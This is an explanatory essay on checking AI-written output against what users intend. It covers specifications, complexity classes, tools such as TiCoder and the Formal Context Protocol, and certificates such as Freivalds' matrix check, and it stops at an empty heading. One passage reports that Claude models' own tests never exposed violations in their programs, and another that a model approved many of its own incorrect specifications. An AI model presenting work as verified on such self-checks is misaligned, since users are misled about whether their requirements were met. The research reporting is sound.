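# Verifying AI output against user intent: when checking is easy, costly or undecidable

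## What it means to check an output, and how that differs from understanding it

Verifying an AI system's output means establishing that it meets the user's intent, which is what the user needs from the output, including whatever they did not think to say. Some outputs can be checked with a glance or a short calculation, while others take experts years, and no procedure can judge every computer program correctly. The subject draws on software engineering, where people have long had to decide whether a product meets its requirements, and on theoretical computer science, which studies the questions a machine can answer and how much computation the answers require.

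### One request, followed through

*Interactive AI Alignment* (Terry, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of someone asking an AI coding assistant to "write me a to-do app" to describe a three-step cycle, in which the user gives the system an input, the system acts on it, and the user assesses the result and decides what to do next. Often the user makes another request, and the cycle repeats.

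The request leaves nearly everything open, including the programming language, the device and the features, so the assistant has to fill these gaps. It might first display its interpretation (in Terry and colleagues' example, an app in JavaScript and HTML that lets users add and delete items), or it might start writing code immediately. Either way, the user soon has dozens or hundreds of lines of code and must work out whether the code produces the app they had in mind. They could run it in a sandbox, an isolated environment where a faulty program does no damage, and try the app. They could also read the code, if they know how.

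People have always had to look at what a computer did for them. In older software, users performed one operation at a time, such as deleting a word or drawing a line, and each had a small visible effect, so they saw the intermediate results as they worked. The user of an AI system states an outcome and performs none of the steps, so they look at the work only at the end.

Reviewers also have much more to read. Code review, in which a colleague reads a change before it goes into the product, used to keep pace because a senior engineer could read code faster than a junior one could write it (Osmani 2026, *Agentic Code Review*). AI agents now write code faster than a senior engineer can read it. At Meta, the lines of code in each change rose by 106% over a year and the number of changes per developer by 51%, while the share of changes reviewed within a day fell (Houck 2026, *What are code reviews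 even for?*). If both figures cover the same changes, each developer now sends reviewers roughly three times as much code. Having another AI do the reading does not obviously solve this. A survey of 2,590 people at one large software company found no link between using AI for review and having less trouble keeping up (Murphy-Hill 2026, *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*).

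### Verifying, understanding and explaining

Terry and colleagues split the assessment step into verifying that the output correctly and completely fulfils the user's intent, and understanding what the output is and why it works. They regard understanding as a much stronger requirement. A user can click through the finished to-do app and find that it does everything they wanted without knowing what any line of the code does. A programmer can also follow every line and still not know that the user wanted a list to share with the rest of the household.

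Explaining why the system produced an output is different from both checking it and understanding it. Perhaps the assistant wrote the app in JavaScript because most of the to-do apps in its training data use it. That would be a fact about the assistant, and possibly a helpful one, but whether the app works wouldn't depend on it.

A person checking an output has to understand the requirement and the evidence, but does not always have to understand the output itself. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, define verification as a user's ability to assess whether a coding agent's output is correct for the task, and add that this presupposes an ability to understand what the agent produced. That is plainly true for a user who checks code by reading it, but it seems too strong as a general rule. *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) gives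 the example of a completed Sudoku, which takes seconds to check. The checker needs to understand the rules of Sudoku, but not how the solver got there. Wang and colleagues themselves recommend visual previews for people who cannot program, and a preview helps because it lets someone judge the app without reading its code.

Terry and colleagues give three cases that show how far the cost of verification can vary:

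- A user can usually tell at a glance whether a generated image is what they wanted.
- The correctness of arbitrary code is undecidable: no single procedure gives the right verdict on every program.
- A panel of twelve referees worked for four years on a machine-assisted proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres, and concluded that they could not certify it.

Even an image becomes harder to check when the prompt lists many objects, because the user has to look for each one rather than glance at the whole. Terry and colleagues suggest an interface that would link each word of the prompt to the matching region of the picture.

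### Fidelity and conformance

Someone looking at a generated picture compares it directly with their intent. Most other checks use a specification, a written criterion that stands in for the intent and is precise enough to check. These checks depend on both fidelity, which is whether the specification matches what the user meant, and conformance, which is whether the output satisfies the specification. Even a perfect conformance score provides no evidence about fidelity.

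To-do apps illustrate both links well because developers have built the same one dozens of times. TodoMVC is a collection of versions of a single to-do app, each in a different programming framework, which should all follow one specification in plain English. *Quickstrom* (2022), which presents a testing tool for web applications, translates that document into 300 lines of formal specification and describes the English as "rife with ambiguity". For instance, the English sets out which items should appear when the user switches between filters, but leaves open what happens to text the user has half typed into the entry box. The translation assumes that the text should stay, which is a sensible guess about fidelity made by people rather than by the tool. The tool then checked the conformance link by testing 43 versions of the app against the formal specification. It found faults in 20 of them,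 including all three that the TodoMVC document treats as reference versions. Each test run took under a minute at the tool's default setting.

One of the 20 failures is doubtful. When the user adds an item, that version of the app briefly empties the list before refilling it. The formal specification forbids this but the English one does not, so the tool arguably failed a correct app, which would be a false rejection. A false acceptance, where a wrong output passes, was also possible. The English specification requires the list to survive a page reload, but the translators had not yet formalised that requirement, so an app that lost everything on reload could have passed.

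*Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) gives a starker example, in which GPT-4 wrote a specification for a program that finds the elements two lists share. The specification required every element of the result to appear in both lists, and no element to appear twice in the result. Expert reviewers labelled it "strong", but a program that always returns an empty list satisfies both conditions. The fix is to require that an element be in the result if *and only if* it is in both lists.

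Conformance can often be tested automatically, but fidelity is harder to test. *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts* (2025) explains that a specification will probably require less than the user intended, so many programs satisfy it, and that whatever is missing from the specification is probably also missing from the user's written description. Comparing the two therefore does not reveal the omission. Lahiri concludes that the user is the only authority on whether a specification is correct. Having the AI write tests along with the code does not solve this problem because, as Wang and colleagues observe, the user must then check whether the tests capture the intent.

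Engineers often use "verification" to mean only checking conformance. NASA tells its systems engineers that they verify a product to answer "Was the end product realized right?" and validate it to answer "Was the right end product realized?" Terry and colleagues use "verification" to cover both questions.

Occasionally the two links nearly merge. In *Specifications*, Stoica, Zaharia and colleagues (2024) distinguish a description of what a task should accomplish from a description of how to verify the result, and note that the task "solve x³ − x = 0" supplies both, since an answer can be checked by substituting it into the equation. But substitution only confirms that each proposed number is a solution. If the user wanted *all* the solutions, the answer "x = 1" passes this check but is still wrong, because 0 and −1 also work. Checking that the list is complete requires also knowing that a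 cubic equation has at most three solutions.

### How hard a check can be

The equation example involves two kinds of claim. "There is a number that solves it" is an existence claim, which one example proves. "No number other than these three solves it" is a universal claim, meaning that it covers every case. One counterexample refutes a universal claim, but favourable examples prove it only if they cover all the cases. "Deleted items stay deleted" is a universal claim about a to-do app, since it concerns every possible sequence of clicks. Quickstrom refuted it for one version by finding a sequence that brings a deleted item back: create an item, immediately double-click it, erase its text, press Enter, then click "toggle all". A tester could click around for a long time without finding that sequence.

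Computer scientists have precise terms for how hard such questions are, but the terms apply only to conformance, because they require an exact question and "is this what I meant?" is not exact. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* takes as its basic object the decision problem, a yes-or-no question about a whole family of inputs, such as "is this number prime?" A problem is decidable if one procedure stops with the right answer on every input. Primality is decidable because you can test any number by dividing it by every smaller number above 1.

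Some decidable problems take too long to solve in practice, so theorists also classify them by the number of steps they need. The class P contains those that some procedure can solve in a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of the input's length. One example is deciding whether a fraction can be simplified. For 91/143, the procedure divides the larger number by the smaller, then repeatedly divides the previous divisor by the latest remainder. The remainders are 52, 39, 13 and 0, so 13 divides both numbers and the fraction reduces to 7/11. The number of divisions is at most about five times the number of digits, so hundred-digit numbers need at most about five hundred.

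NP is the class of problems in which every "yes" has a certificate, extra evidence that makes the answer quick to check. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *P vs NP* offers a housing problem. Four hundred students want a hundred dormitory places, and the dean has a list of pairs who must not both get in. Is there an acceptable choice of a hundred? If a colleague proposes one, the list of names is itself the certificate: it contains 4,950 pairs, and one compares each with the dean's list. Finding such a choice by trying every combination is out of the question, because there are more combinations than atoms in the known universe. In symbols, the answer for an input x is yes exactly when

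∃y, |y| ≤ p(|x|), such that R(x, y) holds,

where y is the certificate, p is a polynomial that keeps it short, and R is a check that belongs to P.

Every problem in P is also in NP, so being in NP does not make a problem hard. The P versus NP question is whether the two classes are the same. Most computer scientists expect them to differ, but according to Basu and Sabin's account, nobody had publicly settled the question as of late November 2026.

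The definition of co-NP replaces "there is a y" with "for every y", so these are the problems in which every "no" has a certificate that can be checked quickly. Suppose the dean asks whether the task is impossible because every choice of a hundred students includes a forbidden pair. One acceptable choice proves that the answer is no. A "yes" is a claim about all the combinations, and nobody knows a type of certificate that would be short in every such case. Someone who gives the housing problem to an AI system can therefore check a list of a hundred names, but may have no practical way to check a reply that no acceptable choice exists.

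Some problems, such as whether a number has a divisor between 2 and 10, have certificates for both yes and no answers. The number 91 has such a divisor, and the certificate is 7. The number 143 has none, and the certificate is its factorisation, 11 × 13, since both factors are prime and a number has only one prime factorisation. Anyone can check either answer quickly, though no known method finds the factors of very large numbers in a reasonable time.

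Undecidable problems are harder than all of these, because no single procedure gives the right answer on every input, however long it runs. The classic example is the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will ever finish on a given input. If the program finishes, waiting will show it, but no length of waiting shows that it never will. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no other method works for all programs either, and Rice's theorem extends the result to every non-trivial question about what programs compute. The word "arbitrary" is therefore important in Terry and colleagues' second case, because undecidability rules out a procedure that works for every program, whereas the person with the to-do app has only one program to check.

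## Turning a request into something that can be checked

Checking even one program requires a criterion, and a request in plain English rarely supplies one. Lahiri calls the distance between what a user means and what a program does the intent gap, and illustrates it with the request "given a list of integers, remove duplicates". For the list [1,2,3,2,4], this could mean keeping one copy of each number, which gives [1,2,3,4], or deleting every number that occurs more than once, which gives [1,3,4]. An AI model will typically write code for the first reading. If the user meant the second, the code will still run without an error and look like a sensible answer.

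The ambiguous exercise comes from HumanEval, a widely used set of Python exercises, and its intended answer is [1,3,4]. In *Can Large Language Models Transform Natural Language Intent into Formal Method Postconditions?*, Endres, Fakhoury and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 the exercise's description and asked for postconditions, which are statements about a function's input and output that must hold whenever the function finishes. GPT-4 produced a postcondition for each reading of the description.

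Lahiri's postcondition for the second reading has two lines. In symbols:

every x in the output: count(x, input) = 1

every x in the input with count(x, input) = 1: x ∈ output

The first line rejects [1,2,3,4], because 2 occurs twice in the input. The second line rejects an empty list, which the first would accept. The correct answer, [1,3,4], passes both. So do [4,3,1], whose different order may or may not matter to the user, and [1,1,3,4], which contains a duplicate. The two lines are enough to tell the readings of the request apart, but they don't capture everything the user meant.

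### How much to write down

The easiest specification to write is a test, such as "for [1,2,3,2,4], return [1,3,4]". It takes seconds to write, anyone can read it, and it distinguishes between the two readings of the request. But it covers only one input, so a program that always returns [1,3,4] would pass. How much we can conclude from a larger set of passing tests is partly a statistical question.

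A programmer can instead put the postcondition into the code as a runtime assertion, which the computer evaluates on every call. This works in ordinary languages such as Python and Java and covers every input the program receives. It slows the program a little, and it catches a fault only when a call triggers it, which may happen after release.

In languages such as Dafny, F\* and Verus, a program verifier tries to prove that code satisfies a logical contract for all possible inputs, including those nobody has tested. The contract can also use "for all" and "there exists" over ranges too large to check one value at a time. But for most nontrivial programs, someone has to supply intermediate facts to help the verifier find a proof.

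Domain-specific languages, each built for one kind of task, are at the far end. Lahiri describes 3DGen, a system in which AI agents translate the English documents that define network protocols into descriptions written in a language for data formats. A compiler then turns each description into a parser, a program that reads data in that format, and guarantees that the parser matches the description. 3DGen has produced parsers for 20 standard formats. The remaining doubt is whether each description matches the English document.

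A small language can also help a user who cannot read the code. *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts* presents Astrogator, a tool for Ansible, a language that administrators use to configure servers. The user confirms a short formal query worded much like English, and Astrogator compares the AI-written program with the query. On 21 tasks, it verified correct code in 83% of cases and identified incorrect code in 92%. Some of the generated programs had a subtle error. They were supposed to change a setting named "key" but searched for any line that began with those letters, so they could have overwritten a setting named "keys". A user who knows what they wanted can confirm the query without knowing enough Ansible to spot such an error.

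### Testing the specification

A specification that requires too little causes false acceptances, and one that requires too much causes false rejections. Nobody can compare a specification with the user's intent directly, because the intent exists only in the user's head. People can instead collect some inputs with outputs they know to be right, and use those examples in place of the intent.

Lahiri (2024), in *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages*, builds a measure on this idea. The specification must first accept every known correct output. The tool then damages those outputs and calculates

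score = damaged outputs rejected ÷ damaged outputs tried.

It flips true to false, raises or lowers a number by a random amount, changes a character in a string, or drops or inserts an element in a list. It tries up to five damaged outputs for each test. None of this needs a program, so the check can be done before anyone writes the code.

This exposed the fault in the "common elements" contract, which reviewers had labelled strong although an empty list satisfies it. For the lists [3,4,5,6] and [5,7,4,10], the contract accepts the right answer, [4,5], and rejects [6], which is not in both lists. But it also accepts [4] alone and [5] alone, and it scored only 0.6. Two more contracts labelled strong were also too weak. One, for a function that finds the largest difference between any two numbers in a list, required only that the result be at least as large as every difference, so it would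 accept a million for a list of small numbers.

The examples can be wrong too. In one case, someone had copied the cube of 5 as 25, so a contract for cubing numbers failed its own test. Because of technical limits, the tool could process only 64 of the 153 contracts in the collection.

Endres and colleagues tested postconditions on faulty programs instead of damaged outputs. They had GPT-3.5 write hundreds of solutions to each exercise, some with deliberate errors, kept the distinct faulty ones, and counted how many of these each postcondition exposed. When GPT-4 was asked to capture the whole behaviour of a function, 63% of its postconditions were correct, and the correct ones exposed 85% of the faulty programs on average. When it was asked for one aspect of the behaviour, 77% were correct, but those exposed only 52%. Faults that GPT-3.5 had made by accident were also harder to expose than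 those it had inserted on request, so a score based on artificial faults probably overstates how well a specification catches accidental ones.

Newer models still write incorrect specifications that pass an initial set of tests. *Verus-SpecGym* (2026) evaluated formal specifications for programming-contest problems, then added test cases from "hacks", in which contestants break one another's solutions. The pass rate fell from 77% to 58% for GPT-5.3 Codex, from 82% to 78% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 59% to 51% for Claude Opus 4.6. When GPT-5.3 Codex was asked to judge its own specifications, it approved 49 of 191 incorrect ones.

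### Can AI-written specifications find real bugs?

Endres and colleagues also tried their postconditions on 525 bugs from Defects4J, a collection of historical bugs from large Java projects. The repairs for these bugs had changed 840 functions. For each function, GPT-4 and StarChat, a smaller open model, wrote ten postconditions under each of two prompts. A bug counted as caught if at least one postcondition passed every test on the repaired function and failed a test on the faulty one.

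This caught 64 bugs, or about one in eight. In one of them, a text formatter sometimes produced lines longer than the maximum width given in its documentation. GPT-4, without seeing the faulty code, wrote a postcondition that no line may exceed that width.

The one-in-eight figure pools both models and both prompts. The best single combination caught 47 bugs, or 9%. The researchers could use the repaired function to tell real alarms from false ones, which a programmer hunting an unknown bug can't do. Even in the best combination, only 39% of individual postconditions were correct for the repaired code. This early work used 2023 models, so its rates are weak evidence of what current models would catch.

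A comparison with Daikon, an older tool, is probably more durable. Daikon infers postconditions by running a program and recording what stays true. The researchers ran it on the 101 bugs that either their own postconditions or a rival test-writing system had caught. Daikon's output distinguished the faulty code from the repaired code in only three cases, and in two of those the postcondition was incorrect. Daikon infers correct behaviour from the program, so it usually treats the program's bugs as correct behaviour too.

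### When a model tests its own code

AI models that write tests for existing code can make the same mistake. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) reviews experiments in which model-written tests tended to record what a program did instead of what its author intended. In one experiment, writing the tests from faulty code cut the share of faults they detected from 25% to about 14%. The usual measures of test quality don't reveal this because they are based on whether tests pass and run the code. A test with the wrong expected answer does both when the code is wrong in the same way.

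Formal specifications can also fail to capture the requirement. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) looks at specifications that a model writes for a program known to violate its requirement. A correct specification should make the verifier reject the program. If the program passes, the specification is usually either "misled" (it follows the faulty code) or "weak" (it requires too little to expose the fault). The proposed remedy is to have the model work out what the requirement implies before it sees any code.

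That prevents one way an error can spread, but a misreading of the request can still affect both the code and the tests. A model that takes "remove duplicates" to mean "keep one copy" will write code that keeps one copy and tests that check for [1,2,3,4], even if it writes the tests first. Correcting the misreading requires information from outside the model, and the most direct source is the user.

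### Letting the user choose between readings

*LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation* (Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues, 2024) presents and evaluates TiCoder, a coding assistant that asks the user about examples before it shows any code. A language model writes several candidate programs and several candidate tests. TiCoder runs every test on every program and picks the test that divides the programs most evenly, so that either answer eliminates about half of them. Given a request for a function that recognises "sequences of lowercase letters joined with an underscore", TiCoder might ask whether "aa_bb_cc" should count. If the user says no, it discards every program that accepts that string.

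The researchers tested this with 15 people, nine from academia and six from industry. For each of three short Python tasks, participants had to decide which of five GPT-3.5 suggestions, if any, was right. With no help, they judged correctly 40% of the time. When they approved or rejected two tests first, this rose to 84%. They also reported less mental effort and took no longer.

A third version of the assistant gave the input and asked participants to fill in the expected output. Participants judged correctly 64% of the time, not a statistically significant improvement on 40%. One task was to find the smallest missing number in a sorted list, counting from 0. Everyone who saw the test "[1,2,4,6] gives 0" approved it, but half of those who had to supply the answer themselves wrote 3. A mistake like this makes TiCoder discard every correct program. The researchers conclude that users need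 to be able to skip a question.

They also ran a larger simulation in which each exercise's reference solution answered the questions in place of a user. GPT-4's top suggestion was correct for 67% of exercises with no questions, 82% after one question and 84% after five. A reference solution never gives a wrong answer, so these figures are an upper limit on what real users would achieve.

TiCoder's questions concern single examples, and people seem to find general statements harder to judge. Kaufman and Murali (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, showed 86 Python programmers a function and a postcondition and asked whether the postcondition described the function correctly. The programmers were right about 74% of the correct postconditions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, about what guessing would give. They were about equally confident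 in both cases. English explanations did not help overall, and poor ones made people more confident than no explanation. This is a problem for any scheme that relies on the user to approve a formal specification.

### Comparing independent readings

The Formal Context Protocol (FCP), which Shashank (2026), in *FCP*, published in November 2026, tries to save the user's attention for questions that a computer cannot settle. For code, it works as follows:

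1. A model splits the request into separate requirements, quotes the words behind each one, and flags ambiguous phrases.
2. Two other models each translate the requirements into a formal language. They see neither the program nor each other's work.
3. Conventional software compares the two translations. It also looks for inputs on which the requirements contradict each other and for outputs that the request leaves open. All this can happen before any code exists.
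4. The software runs the program on a large set of inputs concentrated around the boundaries in the request, such as a price threshold. Where it can, it also proves the result for all inputs.
5. FCP certifies a requirement only if the program satisfies both translations, the translations are equivalent, no contradiction involves the requirement, and its wording carries no flag. Anything else goes to the person who made the request, with a concrete example where the software has found one.

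The isolation in step 2 matters a lot. Maji (2026), in *When Verification Is Not Agreement*, had one model turn the eligibility rules of clinical trials into a formal specification and another write code to satisfy it. When both models received the same list of facts extracted from the text, the code passed immediately for 50 of 52 documents, since the shared list left little room for disagreement. When each model worked from the original text, agreement was only 59.3%, even with the same model in both roles, and 34.4% for the most capable pair of models. Maji had told one model to read literally and the other to infer the clinical intent, so some of this disagreement was built into the experiment.

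FCP looks for eight situations in which a proof can succeed although the program does not do what the request means:

| What has gone wrong | Evidence that FCP looks for |
|---|---|
| The formal rule never applies to the program, or no behaviour could break it | A proof that the rule has no effect |
| The assumptions exclude things that the program itself does | A state the program can reach in which no permitted input remains |
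| The formal reading differs from what the request means | An example that one reading accepts and the other rejects |
| The requirements contradict each other | Inputs for which no output satisfies them all |
| The request leaves an output open | Two acceptable runs with the same inputs and different outputs |
| The rules are too weak to notice a change in the program | An altered program that behaves differently and still passes |
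| A rule holds only while some unchecked component behaves well, such as the AI model inside an agent | A violation that appears once that component may do anything |
| The checking software is wrong | Two tools that disagree, or a failure that does not recur on replay |

Software can look for all of these, but it cannot determine whether a reading matches the request, because the request is ordinary prose and has no formal meaning to compare the reading with. It can only produce an example on which two readings differ, for a person to decide between them. The same problem arises in mathematics, where a computer-checked proof may establish a slightly different theorem from the one intended.

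Shashank's main example is a shop that wants a function to calculate the total at checkout. Two of the shop's seven rules are that shipping is free on orders of $50 or more and that adding items must never lower the amount charged. A cart worth $49.99 costs $54.98 with shipping, while a cart worth $50.00 costs $50.00. Adding one cent's worth of goods therefore lowers the charge by $4.98, so no program can obey both rules.

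Three Claude models each wrote the function and tests for it. All three mentioned the contradiction, and each resolved it differently. Haiku charged $4.98 for shipping at exactly $50, which kept the total from falling but broke the free-shipping rule. Sonnet kept free shipping and let the total fall. Opus reduced the shipping fee as the cart approached $50, so shipping on a $49.98 cart was two cents. The models wrote 134, 197 and 745 tests, and none of the tests exposed a problem in the program written by the same model.

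FCP found the contradiction before any code existed and ended with three questions for the shop: which rule takes priority at the threshold, whether the $50 is measured before or after discounts, and which way half a cent rounds. If the shop replies that the total may drop, Sonnet's program passes all the remaining requirements and the other two programs fail the shipping rule.

Across ten coding tasks of this kind, the three models' programs violated 33 requirements. Accepting every program that passed its own tests would have certified all 33 as met, while FCP certified three. On four hardware designs, FCP certified none of the 244 violated requirements, whereas 56 (23%) were certified by accepting whatever the AI-written checks could prove.

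The 33 out of 33 result is less surprising than it sounds, because Shashank had planted a contradiction in every request. Every program therefore had to break some rule, and the models kept working until their tests passed. The models named the contradiction in their written summaries in 25 of 30 cases, so a user would usually have learned of it by reading the summaries, but not by looking only at the test results.

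FCP also certifies rather little until someone answers its questions. For the checkout function, it certified 9 of 27 combinations of program and requirement. A review of a short program for reading durations took 43 minutes, certified five requirements and listed 13 open items. For short requests, a simpler alternative is to tell the model to ask questions before coding. Shashank tested both approaches on versions of 20 programming problems that had been made ambiguous, inconsistent or incomplete. FCP asked a question backed by its own calculations on 34 of the 53 versions it managed to review. The same model, with only the instruction and no tools, asked about 56 of 60. FCP's questions come with computed evidence, but it did not find more of the problems in requests this short.

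### What agreement shows

All three of FCP's false acceptances in code came from one task, a gift card with a $500 limit and a $5 bonus for loading $100 or more. The request called for an error on any load that would take the card over the limit, but did not specify whether the bonus counts. Under Shashank's literal reference reading, the card must accept a load of $495.01, even though the bonus then takes the balance to $500.01. Both translating models and all three coding models counted the bonus and refused the load. Their reading is reasonable, and many shops might prefer it, but the experiment treated the literal reading as the user's intent.

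If two readings of a requirement disagree about an example, at least one must be wrong, but if they agree, they may both be right or share the same mistake. In the hardware study, the two translating models disagreed on 45 requirements, and each time there was a real error. They agreed on 11 others and were wrong about two of those.

A simple calculation shows what the value of agreement depends on. Suppose each reader independently gets a requirement right with probability p, and two wrong readings happen to match with probability c. Then

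P(right, given agreement) = p² / (p² + (1 − p)² c).

In the hardware study, about 45% of the translations matched the intended meaning, so suppose each translation has a 45% chance of being right. If two wrong translations match a tenth of the time, agreement between two translations raises that chance to 87%. If wrong translations match half the time, agreement raises it only to 57%. Models that share training data and tendencies may well make the same mistakes. In nine of the ten coding tasks, all three models resolved the planted contradiction the same way, and in eight of those nine, their programs gave identical answers on every input tried.

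To fix this, Shashank adds another model, instructed to adopt the interpretation of a flagged phrase that none of the other models chose. This removed the three false acceptances. But Shashank designed the step after seeing the failure, and it can help only when a model has flagged a phrase as ambiguous.

All the evidence on these methods comes from small studies. The TiCoder study had 15 participants. The FCP study used four hardware designs and ten short coding tasks. The experimenter planted the contradictions, and all the readers and programmers were Claude models. The study counted the questions a user would have to answer but did not measure how long people take to answer them or how often they get them wrong.

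### What only the user can answer

Software can show the shop owner that a customer pays less after adding an item. It cannot determine whether the owner would rather give up the shipping fee, smooth out the threshold or accept the drop, because the owner asked for both rules without ranking them. It also cannot determine whether "remove duplicates" should leave any 2s in the list. More computing power or a better model might improve the guess, but it would still be a guess about a preference the user has not expressed.

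Users may not have some of these preferences until somebody asks. Few people who request a checkout function have thought about how to round half a cent, and the right answer may be that either way is fine. FCP records such answers and applies them to every later program written for the same request, so the user has to answer each question only once.

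## Answers that carry their own evidence: certificates and computer-checked proofs

Once a user has settled what they want, some answers are easy to check however hard they were to find. Suppose someone asks for two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051. Dividing by each prime in turn (2, 3, 5 and so on) gives an answer at the 23rd attempt, when 83 goes in exactly 97 times. Checking the answer "83 × 97" takes one multiplication. The check is equally reliable whether the answer came from a careful search, a lucky guess or an AI model that is usually wrong.

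The larger a number is, the harder it is to find its prime factors compared with checking them. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (2024) gives the example of two 1,000-digit primes. A computer can confirm in a split second that they multiply to a given number, but recovering them from the product is practically impossible, and internet security depends on that difficulty.

A counterexample to a universal claim can also be tested. Fortune (2026) reported that in July 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. The conjecture concerns maps that turn one list of numbers into another by polynomial formulas. A map's Jacobian determinant measures how much the map stretches space near each point. According to the conjecture, if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another polynomial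 map undoes the first. To check a counterexample, one can calculate the determinant and then confirm that the map sends two different points to the same place, since nothing can undo a map that merges two points. Checking this counterexample was quick and straightforward once it had been found, according to *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics—at Least Not Yet* (2026).

The program that finds an example therefore does not have to be reliable. *A Machine-Checked Proof that Gardam's Ã₂ Lattice Does Not Have Unique Products* (2026) proves that an infinite group lacks a certain property, using data that an ordinary search program produced. Nobody verified the search program, but a proof assistant rechecked the data, so a bug in the program could not have made the theorem false.

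### Checking a matrix product with coin tosses

Some answers are quick to check only if the checker accepts a tiny chance of error. One example is the product of two matrices, which are grids of numbers. The schoolbook method for multiplying two n × n matrices A and B computes n² entries with n multiplications each, or n³ multiplications in total. For 1,000 × 1,000 matrices, that is a billion. If a program returns a matrix C, checking whether C = AB by multiplying again takes another billion.

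In 1977 the computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds described a much cheaper check:

1. Toss a coin n times to make a column r of 0s and 1s.
2. Multiply B by r, then multiply A by the result. This gives A(Br).
3. Multiply C by r.
4. Reject C if the two columns differ.

A correct product always passes, because A(Br) = (AB)r = Cr. To see how often a wrong product passes, let D = AB − C. If C is wrong, D has a non-zero entry d somewhere, say in row i and column j. The product passes only if every entry of Dr is zero, and entry i is

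(Dr)ᵢ = d·rⱼ + s,

where s is the contribution from the rest of the row. Imagine tossing the coin for rⱼ last, so that s already has its value. The entry will be s if the coin gives 0 and s + d if it gives 1. These two numbers differ, so at most one of them is zero. Whatever the other tosses were, the last one exposes the error with a probability of at least 1/2.

For instance, the product of the matrices with rows (1, 2), (3, 4) and (5, 6), (7, 8) has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). Suppose the program returns 51 instead of 50. Checking with the column (0, 1) or (1, 1) reveals the error, but checking with (0, 0) or (1, 0) does not, so a check with one of these four columns chosen at random has exactly a one-half chance of accepting the wrong product.

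Each repeat of the check with fresh coin tosses at least halves the chance that a wrong product passes, so after 20 rounds that chance is at most 1 in 1,048,576. Each round multiplies a matrix by a column three times, which takes 3n² multiplications, or three million for n = 1,000. Twenty rounds take 60 million, about a seventeenth of the billion needed to multiply the matrices again. For 10,000 × 10,000 matrices, twenty rounds take six billion multiplications and redoing the product takes a trillion.

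This guarantee holds for any wrong answer, even one designed to pass the check, as long as the checker tosses the coins after receiving the answer. It also requires exact arithmetic. If the computer rounds its results, a correct product may fail an exact comparison, so the checker has to choose a tolerance, which might let small errors through.

### Evidence that no solution exists

Some impossible versions of the dean's housing problem have a short certificate, though no known kind of certificate is short for all of them. Suppose an AI system sorts the 400 students into 99 groups so that every pair within a group is on the dean's list of forbidden pairs. Any hundred students must then include two from the same group, so no acceptable choice exists. If 95 of the groups have four students and the other four have five, the dean can check the certificate by looking up only 610 pairs.

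The forbidden pairs may not fall into such convenient groups, so computer scientists also use a more general kind of certificate. They translate the problem into conditions on variables that are each true or false, and give the conditions to a program called a SAT solver. Take these four conditions:

- a or b
- a or not b
- not a or b
- not a or not b

If "a or b" and "a or not b" both hold, then a must be true, whatever b is. In the same way, the remaining conditions force a to be false. No assignment can make a both true and false, so the conditions are unsatisfiable. A solver can record each new condition it derives until it reaches a contradiction, and a much simpler program can then confirm that every line follows from earlier ones. DRAT is a widely used format for these records. The paper on Gardam's Ã₂ lattice cites work by Tabei that uses both kinds of evidence. Independent scripts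 check the examples, and solvers certify that no examples exist in other cases, partly with DRAT proofs.

These records can be huge. A solution is a single list of values, but a refutation has to rule out every possible list, and it stays short only if each step eliminates a great many of them. Armin Haken proved in 1985 that if each step may combine only two conditions, as above, the number of steps needed to show that n + 1 pigeons cannot each have their own hole when there are only n holes grows exponentially with n. People see at once that there are too few holes, and the same argument settles the dean's 99 groups. More powerful rules allow shorter refutations of the pigeon problem, but nobody has found rules that keep refutations short for every problem.

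A colouring problem that Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek solved in 2016 shows how much evidence for a positive answer and evidence for a negative one can differ in size. They asked how far the whole numbers, starting from 1, can be coloured red or blue so that no solution of a² + b² = c² has all three numbers in the same colour. This is possible up to 7,824, as a list of 7,824 colours shows. The proof that it is impossible up to 7,825 took up about 200 terabytes.

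### Which tasks are easier to check than to do

Jason Wei (2025), in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, argues that the gap between solving and checking also predicts what AI systems will learn to do. In reinforcement learning, a system tries many answers and receives a score for each, so a task that a program can score cheaply provides a lot of training. Wei's "verifier's law" is that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to solve it. He lists five properties that help:

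- People agree on what a good solution is.
- Checking a solution takes seconds.
- A computer can check many solutions at once.
- The result of the check closely tracks the quality of the solution.
- The check can rank solutions instead of only passing or failing them.

He predicts that AI will solve every task that is possible to solve and easy to verify.

Many tasks are no easier to check than to do. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them, and following someone else's data-processing program can take as long as writing one. Some tasks are harder to check. Fact-checking every statement in an essay may take longer than writing it, and a diet of bison and broccoli can be proposed in seconds, but testing whether it is healthy would take years. Wei notes that an answer key or a good set of tests, prepared in advance, can sometimes make checking easier.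 Preparing these takes work, but it is worthwhile when there are many answers to check.

Wei's evidence for the law is that most AI benchmarks have been easy to verify and AI has solved them. He also notes that a benchmark without the first four properties would struggle to become popular. This weakens the evidence, because it leaves few hard-to-verify benchmarks for comparison.

Two of his examples are also harder to check than they look. He writes that any layperson can quickly verify that a website like Instagram works. A layperson can see that the pages load but may miss faults that even developers overlook. Developers had used three faulty to-do apps as reference versions until Quickstrom tested them. His other example is finding the smallest hexagon that holds eleven hexagons of a fixed size, the kind of problem that suits AlphaEvolve, a Google system that generates and scores many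 candidates. A program can easily check that eleven hexagons fit and pick the smaller of two containers. That is enough to train or guide a search, but it doesn't show that no smaller container exists.

Mathematical proofs used to be slow to check, since a referee could spend months on one paper. Computer checking has made them fit Wei's list much better. In 2026, AI systems produced formal proofs of major theorems in a volume too large for any group of referees to read.

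### How a computer checks a claim about every case

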